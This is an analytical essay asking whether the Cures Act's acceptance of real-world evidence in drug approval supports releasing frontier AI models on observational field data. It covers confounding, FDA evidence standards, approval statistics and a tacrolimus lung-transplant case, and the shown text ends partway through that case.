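# Real-World Evidence in Place of Randomised Trials: Does the Cures Act Support Deploying AI Systems on Observational Evidence?

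## The question and the terms it needs

The 21st Century Cures Act is a United States law of December 2016 on medical research and the approval of medical products. It directed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that approves medicines for sale there, to explore the use of *real-world evidence*. The U.S. Code, under *Utilizing real world evidence*, defines this as data on a drug's use, benefits or risks from sources other than traditional clinical trials. Insurance claims and patient registries are typical sources. Herder and Cortez, in *A "DESI" for Devices?*, describe the Act as a tipping point in a shift from evidence gathered before a product goes on sale towards evidence gathered afterwards. They date the start of this shift to the HIV/AIDS crisis of the 1980s.

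Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar choice between testing a system at length before anyone uses it and releasing it to learn from what happens. The choice matters most for *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Someone who favours early release can cite the Act and argue that if a regulator as strict as the FDA accepts records of use in place of trials, AI should not have to meet a higher bar. Whether the comparison works depends on what the FDA accepts, for which drugs, and how often such evidence has turned out to be right.

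### How the FDA approves a drug

A company tests a new compound in the laboratory and in animals, then in people. The human studies start small and end with Phase 3 trials, which are large and meant to establish whether patients do better on the drug. If the results look good, the company applies to sell the drug. According to *Step 4*, the FDA's public guide to drug review, the application must contain reports on all studies, data and analyses. The review team then has 6 to 10 months. A medical officer and a statistician review the clinical data, a pharmacologist reviews the animal data, and inspectors visit study sites to look for fabricated, manipulated or withheld results. A senior official makes the decision. The FDA and the company also agree on the labelling, which tells doctors what the drug is for and how to use it. Doctors may still prescribe an approved drug for other purposes,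 so records often exist of uses that the FDA has never reviewed.

The law requires *substantial evidence* that the drug works, meaning evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". Reviewers need such evidence to distinguish the drug's effect from spontaneous changes in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation, according to the FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). For a long time the FDA's standard was two rigorous studies, though the law also lets it accept one study with *confirmatory evidence*, meaning further data that support that study. In February 2026 the agency's leaders announced that one study would become the default, according to The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026). Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA's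 shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former senior FDA officials had concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy.

### What a randomised trial controls for

A *randomised trial* is a study that assigns people or tasks to a treatment by chance, so that the groups differ only by luck and by the treatment. The control group, which does not receive the treatment, shows what would have happened without it. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), an international guideline that the agency adopted, says the main advantage of chance assignment is that it prevents systematic differences between the groups in anything, known or unknown, that could affect the outcome. Many trials also use blinding, where neither patients nor investigators know who received the drug, so that their hopes and expectations do not affect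 the results.

An *observational study* compares outcomes among people whose treatment the researcher did not assign. Its weak point is *confounding*, the distortion that arises when something influences both who gets a treatment and the outcome.

Suppose 2,000 people can choose to take a pill that does nothing. Half are healthy and half are frail. Over the next year, 5% of the healthy and 20% of the frail will die. Healthy people tend to look after themselves, so 800 of them take the pill, while only 200 of the frail do.

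| | Took the pill | Deaths | Did not take it | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 800 | 40 (5%) | 200 | 10 (5%) |
| Frail people | 200 | 40 (20%) | 800 | 160 (20%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 80 (8%) | 1,000 | 170 (17%) |

Anyone who sees only the bottom row will conclude that the pill cuts deaths by more than half. If a coin toss had decided who took it, each group would have had about 500 healthy and 500 frail people, and about 125 deaths. A bigger sample would not help. With two million people, the bottom row would still show 8% and 17%, and the wrong conclusion would look even more certain. Researchers can correct the error by comparing healthy people with healthy people and frail people with frail people, which they call adjustment, but only if somebody recorded who was frail.

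This happens with real treatments. *How Do You Know Which Health Care Effectiveness Research You Can Trust?* (Soumerai, Starr and Majumdar, 2015) describes how observational studies suggested for decades that hormone therapy after the menopause protected the heart. By the 1990s about half of postmenopausal women in the United States were taking it. Then the largest randomised trial found more heart attacks and strokes among women on the therapy. In the observational studies, the women who had chosen it differed from the rest in health, money and habits. The paper also discusses flu vaccination of the elderly. In one group of 3,415 pneumonia patients, 68% of those vaccinated against flu had also had a pneumococcal vaccine, compared with 9% of the others. A separate team found that vaccinated old people also died less often, by about the same margin, outside the flu season, when the vaccine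 could hardly be the cause.

Their closest example to AI is hospital software. Many studies compared hospitals that volunteered to adopt health information technology with hospitals that lagged behind, but the volunteers already tended to have more experienced doctors and healthier patients. Later randomised trials did not reproduce the savings in money and lives that the weaker studies had suggested.

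The Coronary Drug Project, a trial in men who had survived a heart attack, offers an unusually clean check on how well adjustment can repair this. Researchers noticed in 1980 that, among men given a placebo, those who took it faithfully survived more often than those who did not. Statistical adjustment at the time could not remove the gap. Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, reanalysed the 2,787 men in the placebo group with newer methods, using 39 measurements from the start of the trial and more from visits every four months. An earlier reanalysis of theirs had shrunk the five-year gap from 10.9 percentage points to 2.5, and their main estimate in 2018 was 0.01 points.

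That is encouraging for observational research, with two reservations. The margin of error on the new estimate runs from about −12 to +13 points, so a gap as large as the original one is still possible. Also, everybody knew the right answer was close to zero, because a placebo should not prevent deaths. Researchers studying a real drug have no known answer to check against, and few insurance databases are nearly as detailed as those trial records.

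Some treatments do not need a randomised comparison because doctors can reliably predict what will happen to untreated patients, and so can compare treated patients with past ones. The FDA's 2026 draft accepts such comparisons under several conditions, one being that the effect is so large that bias is unlikely to explain all of it. Janet Woodcock, as director of the FDA's drug centre, told a workshop that most drugs have "only … an incremental effect" and that randomisation is needed for these, as reported by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. She also asked whether researchers could randomise patients within the ordinary healthcare system and follow them through its routine records. Such a study would produce real-world evidence and still be a randomised trial, so endorsing real-world evidence does not necessarily mean endorsing observational studies.

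### How evaluators judge frontier models

In the United States, a developer does not need FDA-style approval to release a frontier model. The developer decides whether to release it, largely on the basis of *designed tests*, which are evaluations in which the evaluator sets the tasks, the conditions and the measure of success. The evaluator may give the model exam questions or a programming job that a computer can check. The evaluator may also put the model in a simulated workplace to see whether it stays within its instructions, or have people try to coax dangerous information out of it.

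Designed tests avoid the problem with the useless pill, because the evaluator chooses the tasks and can give the same ones to every model. But they still aren't equivalent to a drug trial. Most measure what a model can or will do under test conditions, while a drug trial measures how people fare with the treatment compared with how they would have fared without it. To learn that about an AI system, a researcher has to assign people or tasks to conditions with and without it.

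*Field data* are records, collected after release, of how a system is used and what happens afterwards, such as usage logs, incident reports and crash records. They cover people using the system for their own purposes, including uses that no evaluator thought of. But they share the weakness of observational studies. Programmers who adopt an AI tool early may already have been faster than their colleagues, and a user who quietly gives up on a system may leave no record of why.

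Observational evidence is better suited to studying harms. Soumerai and colleagues consider observational findings on side effects often more credible than findings on benefits, because patients do not choose to be harmed. Detecting rare harms also requires more people than any trial can enrol. Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, follows about 1 in 500,000 flu vaccinations, and a study of a few thousand people would almost certainly miss it. A widely used AI system can quickly produce 500,000 interactions, but the records will reveal a rare harm only if someone can recognise it and connect it to the system.

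A developer deciding on a *first release* has no field data on the system, because such data exist only once it is in use. The developer has designed tests and perhaps the records of an earlier model, which are informative only to the extent that the two models behave alike. A developer deciding whether to *widen or continue* use has records of the system itself. A limited release to selected customers provides some field data before a wider release, but those customers resemble the hospitals that volunteered for new software, and a system that does well with them may do worse with everyone else.

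Drugs have the same division. The Cures Act names two purposes for real-world evidence: new uses of approved drugs and studies required after approval. In both cases, the drug has already passed at least one full review.

### Speed against evidence

Let *p* be the chance that a product works, *B* the benefit if it does and *H* the harm if it does not. Approval does more good than refusal when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*.

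The rule is old in medicine. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes Pauker and Kassirer's version, in which a doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis should treat if the chance of disease exceeds 1/(1 + *B*/*H*). Rearranging the approval rule gives the same threshold for *p*. The product must be more likely than not to work if benefit and harm are equally large, but any chance above 10% is enough if the benefit is nine times the harm.

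A regulator can also wait for better evidence. Suppose a trial would take up a share *d* of the product's useful life and would certainly give the right answer. Waiting would then avoid the expected harm, (1 − *p*)*H*, but lose *dpB* of the expected benefit. It is the better choice when (1 − *p*)*H* is larger than *dpB*.

A hypothetical drug has a 60% chance of working, and doctors will use it for ten years until something better replaces it. If it works, it will save 1,000 lives over the ten years; if it fails, 1,000 people will die from side effects or from missing out on better care. A randomised trial would take two years, and the drug would have a 90% chance of passing if it works and a 2.5% chance if it doesn't. A regulator could instead approve the drug at once and withdraw it after two years if the records of its use look bad.

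| Decision | Calculation | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Approve now and keep it on sale | 600 − 400 | 200 |
| Wait two years for a randomised trial | 0.8 × (540 − 10) | 424 |
| Approve now; records expose every failure after two years | 600 − 0.2 × 400 | 520 |
| Approve now; records expose half of all failures after two years | 600 − 0.6 × 400 | 360 |

Approval passes the simple rule because 600 is more than 400, but waiting for the trial saves more than twice as many lives. If the drug were less dangerous, so that a failure lost 200 lives, approving it now and leaving it on sale would save more lives than waiting, 520 compared with about 430. Researchers who study the value of information reach similar conclusions with fuller models. *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial* notes that running no trial is sometimes the best choice when enough is already known.

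The case for field data depends on the third row. Early release with good monitoring beats waiting, because patients get the benefit from the first day and the harm lasts only two years. In this example, early release does better than the trial only if the records reveal at least 70% of failures, even if we generously assume that they never make a working drug look like a failure. Confounding lowers the share of failures detected when it makes a useless product look helpful.

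Someone also has to act on the result. Herder and Cortez report that studies after approval regularly take years and seldom improve on the earlier evidence. They also report that the FDA rarely threatens fines or withdrawal when a study runs late or fails to confirm the benefit. The harm must also be a kind that withdrawal can stop. If all of it came in the first month, early release would save 200 lives however good the records were. An AI developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot withdraw the copies.

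### How strict the threshold should be

A randomised trial can still mislead by luck. The FDA commonly uses a one-sided error threshold of 2.5%, so a drug with no effect has a 1 in 40 chance of passing. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the threshold that would do the least expected harm for different diseases, counting both the patients who receive a useless drug and the patients who never receive a good one. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective treatment, the threshold was 23.9% to 27.8%, roughly ten times the usual figure. For prostate cancer it was 1.2% to 1.5%, which makes the usual threshold too lax.

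*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), the working paper behind the article, sets out the model. Each disease gets a severity score between 0 and 1, based on deaths and years lived with disability in the United States. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The harm of a useless drug scores 0.07 for every disease. The model then calculates the trial size and threshold that together minimise the expected harm to health, including harm from delay while the trial runs. The resulting threshold is 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 1.3% for diabetes.

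The principle seems medically sensible, because a dying patient without alternatives loses little by trying a drug that fails. The exact numbers are less reliable, because they assume that half of all drugs entering such a trial work. If the chance is 10% instead, the same formulas give a best threshold for pancreatic cancer of about 4%, down from about 28%. The FDA's 2026 draft makes the related point that the usual 2.5% threshold may be too loose for a single trial of a drug with poor prospects. If 100 drugs in 1,000 work, trials that use this threshold and recognise 80% of the working drugs will pass 80 good drugs and 22 or 23 useless ones.

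Loose thresholds may also change which drugs companies submit. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science (2023)* models a company that knows more about its drug than the regulator does and earns money from approval whether or not the drug works. If a Phase 3 trial costs $50 million, the paper's figure, and a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, testing a drug the company believes is useless is profitable only if approval would bring in more than $2 billion. At a threshold of 28%, approval would need to bring in only about $180 million. More useless drugs would then enter trials, and *p* would fall for every drug tested.

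Isakov and colleagues' result supports the idea that a regulator should sometimes accept weaker proof for the sake of speed, but it does not carry over directly to observational evidence. Their thresholds limit chance errors in randomised trials, where the error rate is known and a larger trial reduces it. The error rate from confounding is not known, and in a large enough study the useless pill would pass a 1% threshold as easily as a 28% one.

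### The argument under test

The case for deploying AI on the model of the Cures Act comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The Act lets approvals rest on observational evidence.
2. Such approvals are reliable enough, and they come sooner.
3. Field data on AI share the features that make them reliable.

Therefore AI systems may be deployed on such evidence.

The first premise concerns law and FDA practice. Testing the claim about reliability requires comparing the conclusions of observational studies with those of randomised trials of the same treatments, and "enough" has to mean enough for the *B* and *H* of the product in question. The comparison with AI is the most open to objection of the three. A drug is the same substance in every pack and mostly harms the people who take it, whereas a developer can change a model from month to month, and a model can harm people who have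 never used it.

In the conclusion, "deployed" also covers both releasing a system for the first time and giving more people access to one already in use. Field data could justify wider access if they are good enough. Before a first release there are no field data on the system, so even if all three premises are true, the argument needs some other evidence to justify that release.

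## What the Cures Act allows and how the FDA has used it

The first premise of the argument for AI is that the Act lets the FDA base approvals on observational evidence. Two short sections of this very long law are relevant to that premise. Section 3022 covers real-world evidence, and section 3031 lets the FDA review some applications using summaries of the clinical data. Much of the rest of the Act deals with research funding, opioid abuse, mental health care and medical records.

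### Section 3022: real-world evidence

Section 3022 requires the Secretary of Health and Human Services, whose department includes the FDA, to set up a programme "to evaluate the potential use of real world evidence". It does not require the FDA to accept such evidence, and it creates no new kind of approval.

Under the section, real-world evidence is "to help to support" the approval of a new use for an approved drug, and "to help to support or satisfy" the requirements for studies after approval. On this wording, it might meet a post-approval requirement by itself, but for a new use it can only add to other evidence.

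Congress changed the definition of real-world evidence within a year. The *21st Century Cures Act* of December 2016 defined it as coming from "sources other than randomized clinical trials". According to the U.S. Code, an amendment of August 2017 replaced "randomized" with "traditional". The original wording excluded all randomised trials, even those run in ordinary clinics with results taken from routine records, the kind Woodcock had asked about. It included conventional trials that gave every patient the drug and had no control group. The new wording probably includes the first kind of trial and excludes the second, although the section does not define "traditional". It also makes statistics on real-world evidence harder to interpret, because a count may include randomised trials.

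The FDA then had to produce a draft framework by December 2018, have a programme running by December 2019 (Congress had originally set 2018) and issue draft guidance for companies by December 2021. The framework had to describe possible sources of real-world evidence, including safety surveillance, observational studies, patient registries, insurance claims and research on outcomes that matter to patients. It also had to cover gaps in the data and the standards for collecting and analysing them, so Congress evidently did not assume that adequate data and methods already existed.

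Under the last clause, nothing in the section stops the FDA from using real-world evidence for other purposes, such as the first approval of a new drug, provided it finds a "sufficient basis" for doing so. The clause also states that the section does not alter the standards of evidence for approval, and it names the substantial evidence standard. A company may therefore include registry data in its first application, but it has to meet the same standard as before.

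Real-world evidence also appears in section 3033, on cell therapies, engineered tissues and similar products. Some of these receive accelerated approval, an early approval based on a measure reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Their makers may be able to meet the follow-up requirements with patient registries or electronic health records. Congress again left the standards of evidence for approval unchanged.

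### The claim about "anecdotal data"

Section 3022 of the Act lists observational studies and insurance claims among the sources of real-world evidence, but it does not excuse a company from a trial that the substantial evidence standard would otherwise require. According to a popular account of the Act, companies may now submit observational studies, insurance claims, patient input and "anecdotal data" in place of full trial results, but the word "anecdotal" does not appear in Section 3022.

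The account has some basis, because the definition is very loose. It covers any data on a drug's use, benefits or risks that come from outside a traditional trial, and a doctor's letter about a single patient would arguably qualify. But meeting the definition only means that the FDA may consider the letter. For approval, the company still needs adequate and well-controlled investigations, and the letter has none of the features that the FDA's regulations expect of these. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's commentary, summarises those features as a clear protocol, a suitable control, ways of choosing and assigning patients that limit bias, protection against bias in patients and observers, reliable measures of response and a sound analysis.

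Individual reports are more useful for detecting side effects, and the "safety surveillance" on the Act's list of sources plausibly includes them. But using them to detect side effects is very different from using them to show that a drug works.

### What the substantial evidence standard permits

Congress left the old approval standard unchanged in the Cures Act, but that standard never required a randomised trial. The statute requires adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug has its claimed effect. According to the FDA's 2026 draft guidance, such an investigation can be an observational study. The regulations also recognise a historical control, in which past patients serve as the comparison group, and the draft cites a 1985 Federal Register notice on this point. An approval could therefore, in principle,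 have rested on non-randomised evidence decades before the Cures Act.

The draft is cautious about how often this will work. It describes comparisons with patients outside the trial as having "a high potential for bias" in many cases. Besides a very large effect, it looks for these features:

- The course of the disease without treatment is well known.
- The outside patients closely resemble the treated ones.
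- Both groups receive similar other treatments.
- The outcome is objective and meaningful, and researchers define and measure it the same way in both groups.
- Researchers start the clock at a comparable point for both groups.

The last condition is easy to overlook. If researchers follow treated patients from the first dose and untreated patients from diagnosis, anyone who died before starting treatment can appear only in the untreated group. The drug will then seem to prolong life even if it has no effect.

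Real-world data can also serve as confirmatory evidence for a single adequate and well-controlled trial. In the FDA's example, a randomised trial shows that a drug markedly improves survival, and a separate registry shows that patients who do not receive the drug usually die soon. The registry is some evidence that the trial's control group did not do unusually badly. Because the registry is not used to measure the drug's effect, confounding matters much less than it would in a comparison of treated and untreated patients.

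The first premise is therefore true only in a weaker form. The FDA may base approvals on observational evidence when it judges a study good enough, but this comes from its reading of an older standard. In the Cures Act, Congress told the agency to explore that option further and expressly disclaimed any decision to accept weaker evidence.

### Section 3031: summaries of clinical data

Section 3031 concerns *supplemental applications*, which companies file to change an existing approval, for instance to add a new use. For some of these, the FDA may rely on a *qualified data summary*, a summary of clinical data showing that the drug is safe and effective for the new use. The FDA decides which uses are suitable. Acceptable data showing that the drug is safe must already exist, and the company must submit all the data behind the summary.

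People who describe this as approval from summaries can easily miss that last requirement. The company submits the full data, though the FDA may decide not to reanalyse them. If a reviewer finds something odd in the summary, the agency already has the data to check it. A company that knows this also has less reason to write a misleading summary. Anyone citing section 3031 as a precedent for judging an AI system by its developer's own summary would also have to require the developer to submit the full data.

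The FDA's *Report of Summary Level Review Under Section 3031 of 21st Century Cures* states that summary level review "is not an approval pathway" and that the standards for safety and effectiveness are unchanged. The summaries are documents that applications already contain, such as the trial protocol, the study reports and the integrated summaries of safety and effectiveness. The agency must publish annual figures, and its table for 2017 to 2023 shows that it has seldom used the option. An efficacy supplement is, broadly, a supplemental application that involves a drug's effectiveness.

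| Year | Approved efficacy supplements | Summary-level reviews | Reviews that also used full datasets | Average months, summary-level | Average months, other supplements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 212 | 1 | 1 | 9.9 | 8.1 |
| 2018 | 248 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| 2019 | 254 | 1 | 1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| 2020 | 259 | 4 | 4 | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| 2021 | 243 | 9 | 6 | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| 2022 | 220 | 5 | 0 | 7.4 | 8.2 |
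| 2023 | 214 | 4 | 4 | 1.2 | 7.9 |
| Total | 1,650 | 25 | 16 | | |

Over seven years, the FDA used summary-level review for 25 of the supplements it approved, or 1.5%. For 16 of those 25, its reviewers seem to have used the full datasets as well. That leaves nine, or about one in 180 approved supplements, for which they relied on the summaries alone.

Weighted by the number of applications, the summary-level reviews took about 5 months on average and the other reviews about 7.9. The summaries may not explain the difference, because this comparison is observational and the FDA chooses which applications get the lighter review, presumably simple ones. The fastest year was 2023, when reviews took 1.2 months on average even though reviewers used the full datasets for all four applications. In 2022 they used the full datasets for none of the five applications, and the average was 7.4 months, not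 much below the 8.2 for ordinary reviews. Skipping the full data therefore does not look like the main source of the speed, although 25 cases are too few to say much more.

### How much real-world evidence regulators use

The FDA said in a December 2025 news release that applications for 35 drugs, vaccines or biologics (medicines derived from living things, such as antibodies) had included real-world evidence since 2016. That is about four a year. The agency also counted more than 250 medical device authorisations involving such evidence over the same period, but said the rate had levelled off. Section 3022 defines real-world evidence only for drugs, and devices come under different legal provisions, so the section accounts for little of the device figure.

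Other counts differ widely, and two papers cite the same earlier study, by Purpura and colleagues, for different results. *Real-World Evidence in Drug Approvals at the European Medicines Agency* (Bachinger, Jankowski and colleagues, 2025) cites it as finding that 31% of FDA approvals from 2019 to 2021 incorporated data from routine care. *Real-World Evidence in FDA Approvals for Labeling Expansion* (Deng, Girman and Ritchey, 2025) cites it for a figure of 64.7%. The count depends heavily on what qualifies as real-world evidence and on whether the evidence has to influence the decision or only appear in the file.

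Deng and colleagues' own study covers the first purpose listed in section 3022, approving new uses for existing drugs. They reviewed 218 decisions from January 2022 to May 2024 in which the FDA added a use or widened the group of patients. They found real-world evidence in the FDA's own documents for three of these decisions. They then searched a trial registry and the medical literature for studies that the companies could have submitted, and found some for another 52. The true share of decisions with real-world evidence could therefore be anywhere from about 1% to about 25%, or higher if companies submitted unpublished studies.

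The uncertainty comes from what the FDA publishes. For a new drug, it releases its reviewers' reports, but for a supplemental application, the public usually gets only the approval letter and the label. From those, outsiders can't tell whether the company left out real-world evidence, whether the FDA received it but gave it little weight, or whether that evidence decided the outcome. In its review documents, the FDA discussed only two of the 88 studies that Deng and colleagues identified. Both concerned the drug Revatio. The reviewers used one as evidence of side effects and noted that the other was unpublished.

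The quality of those 88 studies is also a concern. Three quarters used electronic health records alone, and about two thirds were retrospective. Only 40% reported how they assessed bias, and 36% how they handled missing data. Most of the studies came from literature searches, so these figures describe the evidence available to companies more than the evidence that persuaded the FDA.

Real-world evidence has played a small part in Europe. Bachinger and colleagues found it in 39 (9.2%) of 423 assessment reports that the European Medicines Agency issued from 2020 to 2023. They excluded 20 of the 68 studies in those reports because the information was incomplete or could not be verified. Of the other 48, regulators explicitly supported the use of 14 and rejected 7, and the reports gave no view on 20. Most of the 48 concerned whether the drug worked and only 18 addressed safety, so companies often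 submitted observational data for the purpose it suits least. Counting all 68, the number of studies rose from 20 in 2020 to 24 in 2021, then fell to 13 in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

### The device guidance of December 2025

In its news release, the FDA announced a change that may raise these numbers. The agency had insisted that companies submitting real-world evidence include confidential information on each patient. Many large databases do not release such information, and the FDA said its own expectations had kept most real-world evidence out of product applications. Under new guidance for devices, the agency no longer insists on confidential patient information in every case. It plans to consider a similar change for drugs and biologics.

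The guidance is more measured than the announcement. As quoted in *FDA loosens restrictions on using patient-level RWD in medical device submissions* (Eglovitch, 2025), it says that a company that does not own the data source should still try to obtain data on each participant where these are accessible. If it can't, the FDA may evaluate the evidence anyway, and the company should explain how the missing detail affects the evidence. In a 2023 draft, the FDA had already acknowledged that patient-level data are not always available, but it asked the company to identify who held the data and to consider having that party send them directly to the agency. According to Eglovitch, the draft did not go as far as endorsing the use of these large databases.

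Removing names is very different from supplying only totals, though the publicity for the guidance tends to treat them as the same. A registry can delete every name and address and still provide one row per patient, with age, diagnosis, treatment and outcome. A reviewer can adjust for confounding with such rows almost as well as with the original records. If a database released only totals, the useless pill would look effective. If its owner also divided the patients into healthy and frail, the company could correct for frailty, but a reviewer who suspected that income or smoking mattered as well could not check.

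The device guidance goes further than section 3031 because it covers sources that provide only totals. Section 3031 lets the FDA choose to read a summary, but the company must still submit the data behind it. The guidance lets the FDA consider evidence even when neither the agency nor the company has seen the underlying records. Reviewers will judge such evidence case by case and may give it little weight.

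### Fewer trials for each new drug

The best evidence for the complaint that standards have slipped is the decline in the number of trials per approval. Narayan, Irvin and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, matched every novel drug the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024 with 6,763 registered studies. The average number of studies supporting an approval fell from 3.41 in 2016 to 1.39 in 2024.

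Those averages apparently count a drug once for each of its registered studies, so heavily studied drugs dominate them. In 2023 the average jumped to 2.49, which the paper attributes to one diabetes drug, Brenzavvy, which had nine trials. Without it the average would have been 1.85. If each drug counted once, a drug with nine trials could move the average that far only if there were about 11 drugs that year, and the FDA approves several times as many. The paper's test for a trend also has about as many observations as there were registered studies, far more than the number of drugs.

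The paper's other figures show the same trend and seem less affected by this problem. The share of drugs with three or more trials supporting their approval fell from 59.1% in 2016 to 5.6% in 2024, when 69.4% had just one. The decline is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

The Cures Act may not have caused this decline. Narayan and colleagues say that their study cannot attribute the trend to any one policy, and there are good reasons to suspect other causes. Congress had allowed approval on one trial with confirmatory evidence since 1997, and the decline began long before the Act. Their paper cites earlier research in which the share of approvals with at least two pivotal trials, the main trials behind an approval, fell from about 81% in the mid-1990s to about 53% in 2015–2017. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval*, a study of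 273 drugs and biologics from three periods between 1995 and 2017, also found fewer pivotal trials and less rigorous designs over time, though the trials ran for longer.

The timing also makes the Act an unlikely main cause. Narayan and colleagues report that in 2017 one became the most common number of studies supporting a drug approval. The Act was signed only in December 2016, and its programme on real-world evidence was not due until the end of 2019. Most drugs approved in 2017 had finished their trials before the Act existed. A growing share of drugs for cancer and rare diseases, for which large trials are difficult, could explain part of the trend, and the Covid-19 pandemic may have affected some years. The Act could still have encouraged the FDA to be more flexible, as its critics suspect, but that effect is hard to separate from a trend that had already begun.

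The study also provides little information about real-world evidence because the researchers did not examine the use of non-randomised methods. They found that most of the main evidence came from Phase 3 trials throughout the period. Companies were submitting fewer large trials, but the paper contains no evidence that observational studies replaced them.

### One trial as the default

The FDA made the single trial its default in February 2026. Vinay Prasad, then head of the FDA's biologics centre, and Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, denied that this relaxed the agency's standards (Beaney, 2026, *FDA to allow one pivotal trial instead of two for drug approval*). Non-binding draft guidance followed in June and was open for public comment until 22 September. Arnold & Porter point out that the guidance does not change the statute, but they think it may shift the burden onto the FDA to justify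 asking for a second trial.

The second trial used to catch useless drugs that had passed the first by chance. A useless drug with a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial has a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two independent ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, 80 good drugs and 22 or 23 useless ones passed one trial. If two trials were required, 64 good drugs and, on average, fewer than one useless drug would pass. The second trial removes nearly all the mistakes, but it also rejects 16 good drugs and takes time to run.

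Under the new default, the FDA has to rely mainly on confirmatory evidence to catch useless drugs that pass the single trial. To match a second trial, that evidence would have to catch 39 out of 40 of them. In its draft, the FDA generally expects strong confirmatory evidence to come from other controlled trials, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. Without such evidence, the FDA wants the single trial to be highly persuasive.

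Real-world evidence is one of seven kinds of confirmatory evidence that the FDA described in 2023, according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* (2026), a trade column. The other six come from animal models, drugs of the same class, the natural course of the disease, related uses, the drug's biological mechanism and patients who received the drug outside a trial before its approval. Nobody knows how often an observational study would show that a useless drug doesn't work.

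However, the draft notes that two identical trials can share a hidden flaw, and that results from two differently designed trials may therefore be more convincing. An observational study has different weaknesses from a randomised trial. For instance, if a trial enrolled only fairly healthy patients, a good registry might show that the drug helps frail patients less, which a repeat of the same trial would miss.

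European regulators have been more cautious. Since 2001, they have accepted applications with a single study, but only if the study is "exceptionally compelling" and its statistics are considerably stronger than usual. In September 2026, according to Clinical Supply Leader, the European Medicines Agency's leaders argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position".

### Two opposite complaints

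Critics of the Act say that it lowered the FDA's standards. *Food and Drug Administration novel drug decisions in 2017*, a study of that year's approvals, says the Act relaxed some standards by allowing fewer supporting studies for priority conditions and putting less emphasis on randomised trials. This is wrong about what sections 3022 and 3031 say, though there is good evidence that the FDA accepts fewer studies in practice.

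Narayan and colleagues also raise concerns about who produces the evidence and how long it takes to become public. The share of registered studies with industry sponsorship rose from 44.6% for drugs approved in 2016 to 80.4% for those approved in 2024. Companies and researchers took well over a year, on average, to post their results publicly. The paper does not show that patients have come to more harm. The researchers are now tracking later safety warnings and withdrawals, which would test this more directly.

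Other people complain that the FDA has been too slow to use real-world evidence. The agency's own leadership took this view in December 2025, when Makary said "unnecessary barriers" had kept such evidence from bringing treatments to patients faster. RAPS's *Docket commenters call for flexibility in rare disease trial design and evidence* reports that, outside the agency, a few respondents to a consultation on rare diseases asked the FDA to reconsider its focus on randomised trials. Their case is strongest where there are too few patients for an ordinary trial.

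Both complaints can be right, because the FDA has come to accept fewer trials for each drug and has also made little use of observational evidence. The second fact is the bigger problem for the AI argument. Ten years after Congress asked the FDA to explore real-world evidence, the agency can point to 35 medicines with such evidence in their applications, and this count does not measure how much the evidence mattered in any of them. It may have been a minor supplement to a large trial in some applications, but in a few, such as the one for the transplant drug tacrolimus, it took the place of a new randomised trial.

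## Tacrolimus, selinexor and leucovorin: three drugs judged without a new randomised trial

Tacrolimus suppresses the immune system to keep it from attacking a transplanted organ. The FDA approved it for liver transplants in 1994, under the brand name Prograf, and later for kidney and heart transplants. Doctors also gave it to lung transplant patients, although the FDA had never reviewed that use, and eventually most lung recipients were taking it. A trial of tacrolimus against no treatment would have left half the patients without protection against rejection. The manufacturer, Astellas, submitted an observational study instead, and the FDA approved the new use in July 2021.

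### Tacrolimus and the transplant registry

The data came from the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which covers every lung transplant in the United States. Transplant centres supply most of the records, which are checked for quality and updated monthly, according to *Survival improvement with sirolimus plus tacrolimus immunosuppression for treatment of bronchiolitis obliterans*, a later study that used the same registry. Astellas supplemented these records with the Death Master File, the Social Security Administration's list of deaths. A hospital that loses touch with a patient may not know that the patient has died.

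The study covered transplants from 1999 to 2017. It counted how many patients died or lost the transplant within a year of leaving hospital (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA official offers examples of RWE being used to secure drug approval*). All the patients in the table below took tacrolimus with one of two other immunosuppressants. The figures come from Astellas (2021).

| Patients | Taken with tacrolimus | Number | Transplant surviving at one year |
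|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | Mycophenolate mofetil | 15,478 | 90.9% |
| Adults | Azathioprine | 4,263 | 90.8% |
| Children | Mycophenolate mofetil | 450 | 91.7% |
| Children | Azathioprine | 72 | 84.7% |

The gap of seven percentage points between the two groups of children could easily be due to chance, since one group had only 72. Doctors chose which drug each child received, so even a larger gap would not show that one combination was better.

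The figures also leave out anyone who died before leaving hospital. If 5 in 100 patients died before discharge, a survival rate of 90.9% after discharge would mean about 86% survival from the day of the operation. This omission hardly matters here, though it would be a serious flaw in a comparison between two good drugs. The comparison was with what happens to a transplanted organ when the patient takes little or no immunosuppression. Doctors knew that outcome well from past experience, and the FDA called the improvement over it "dramatic".

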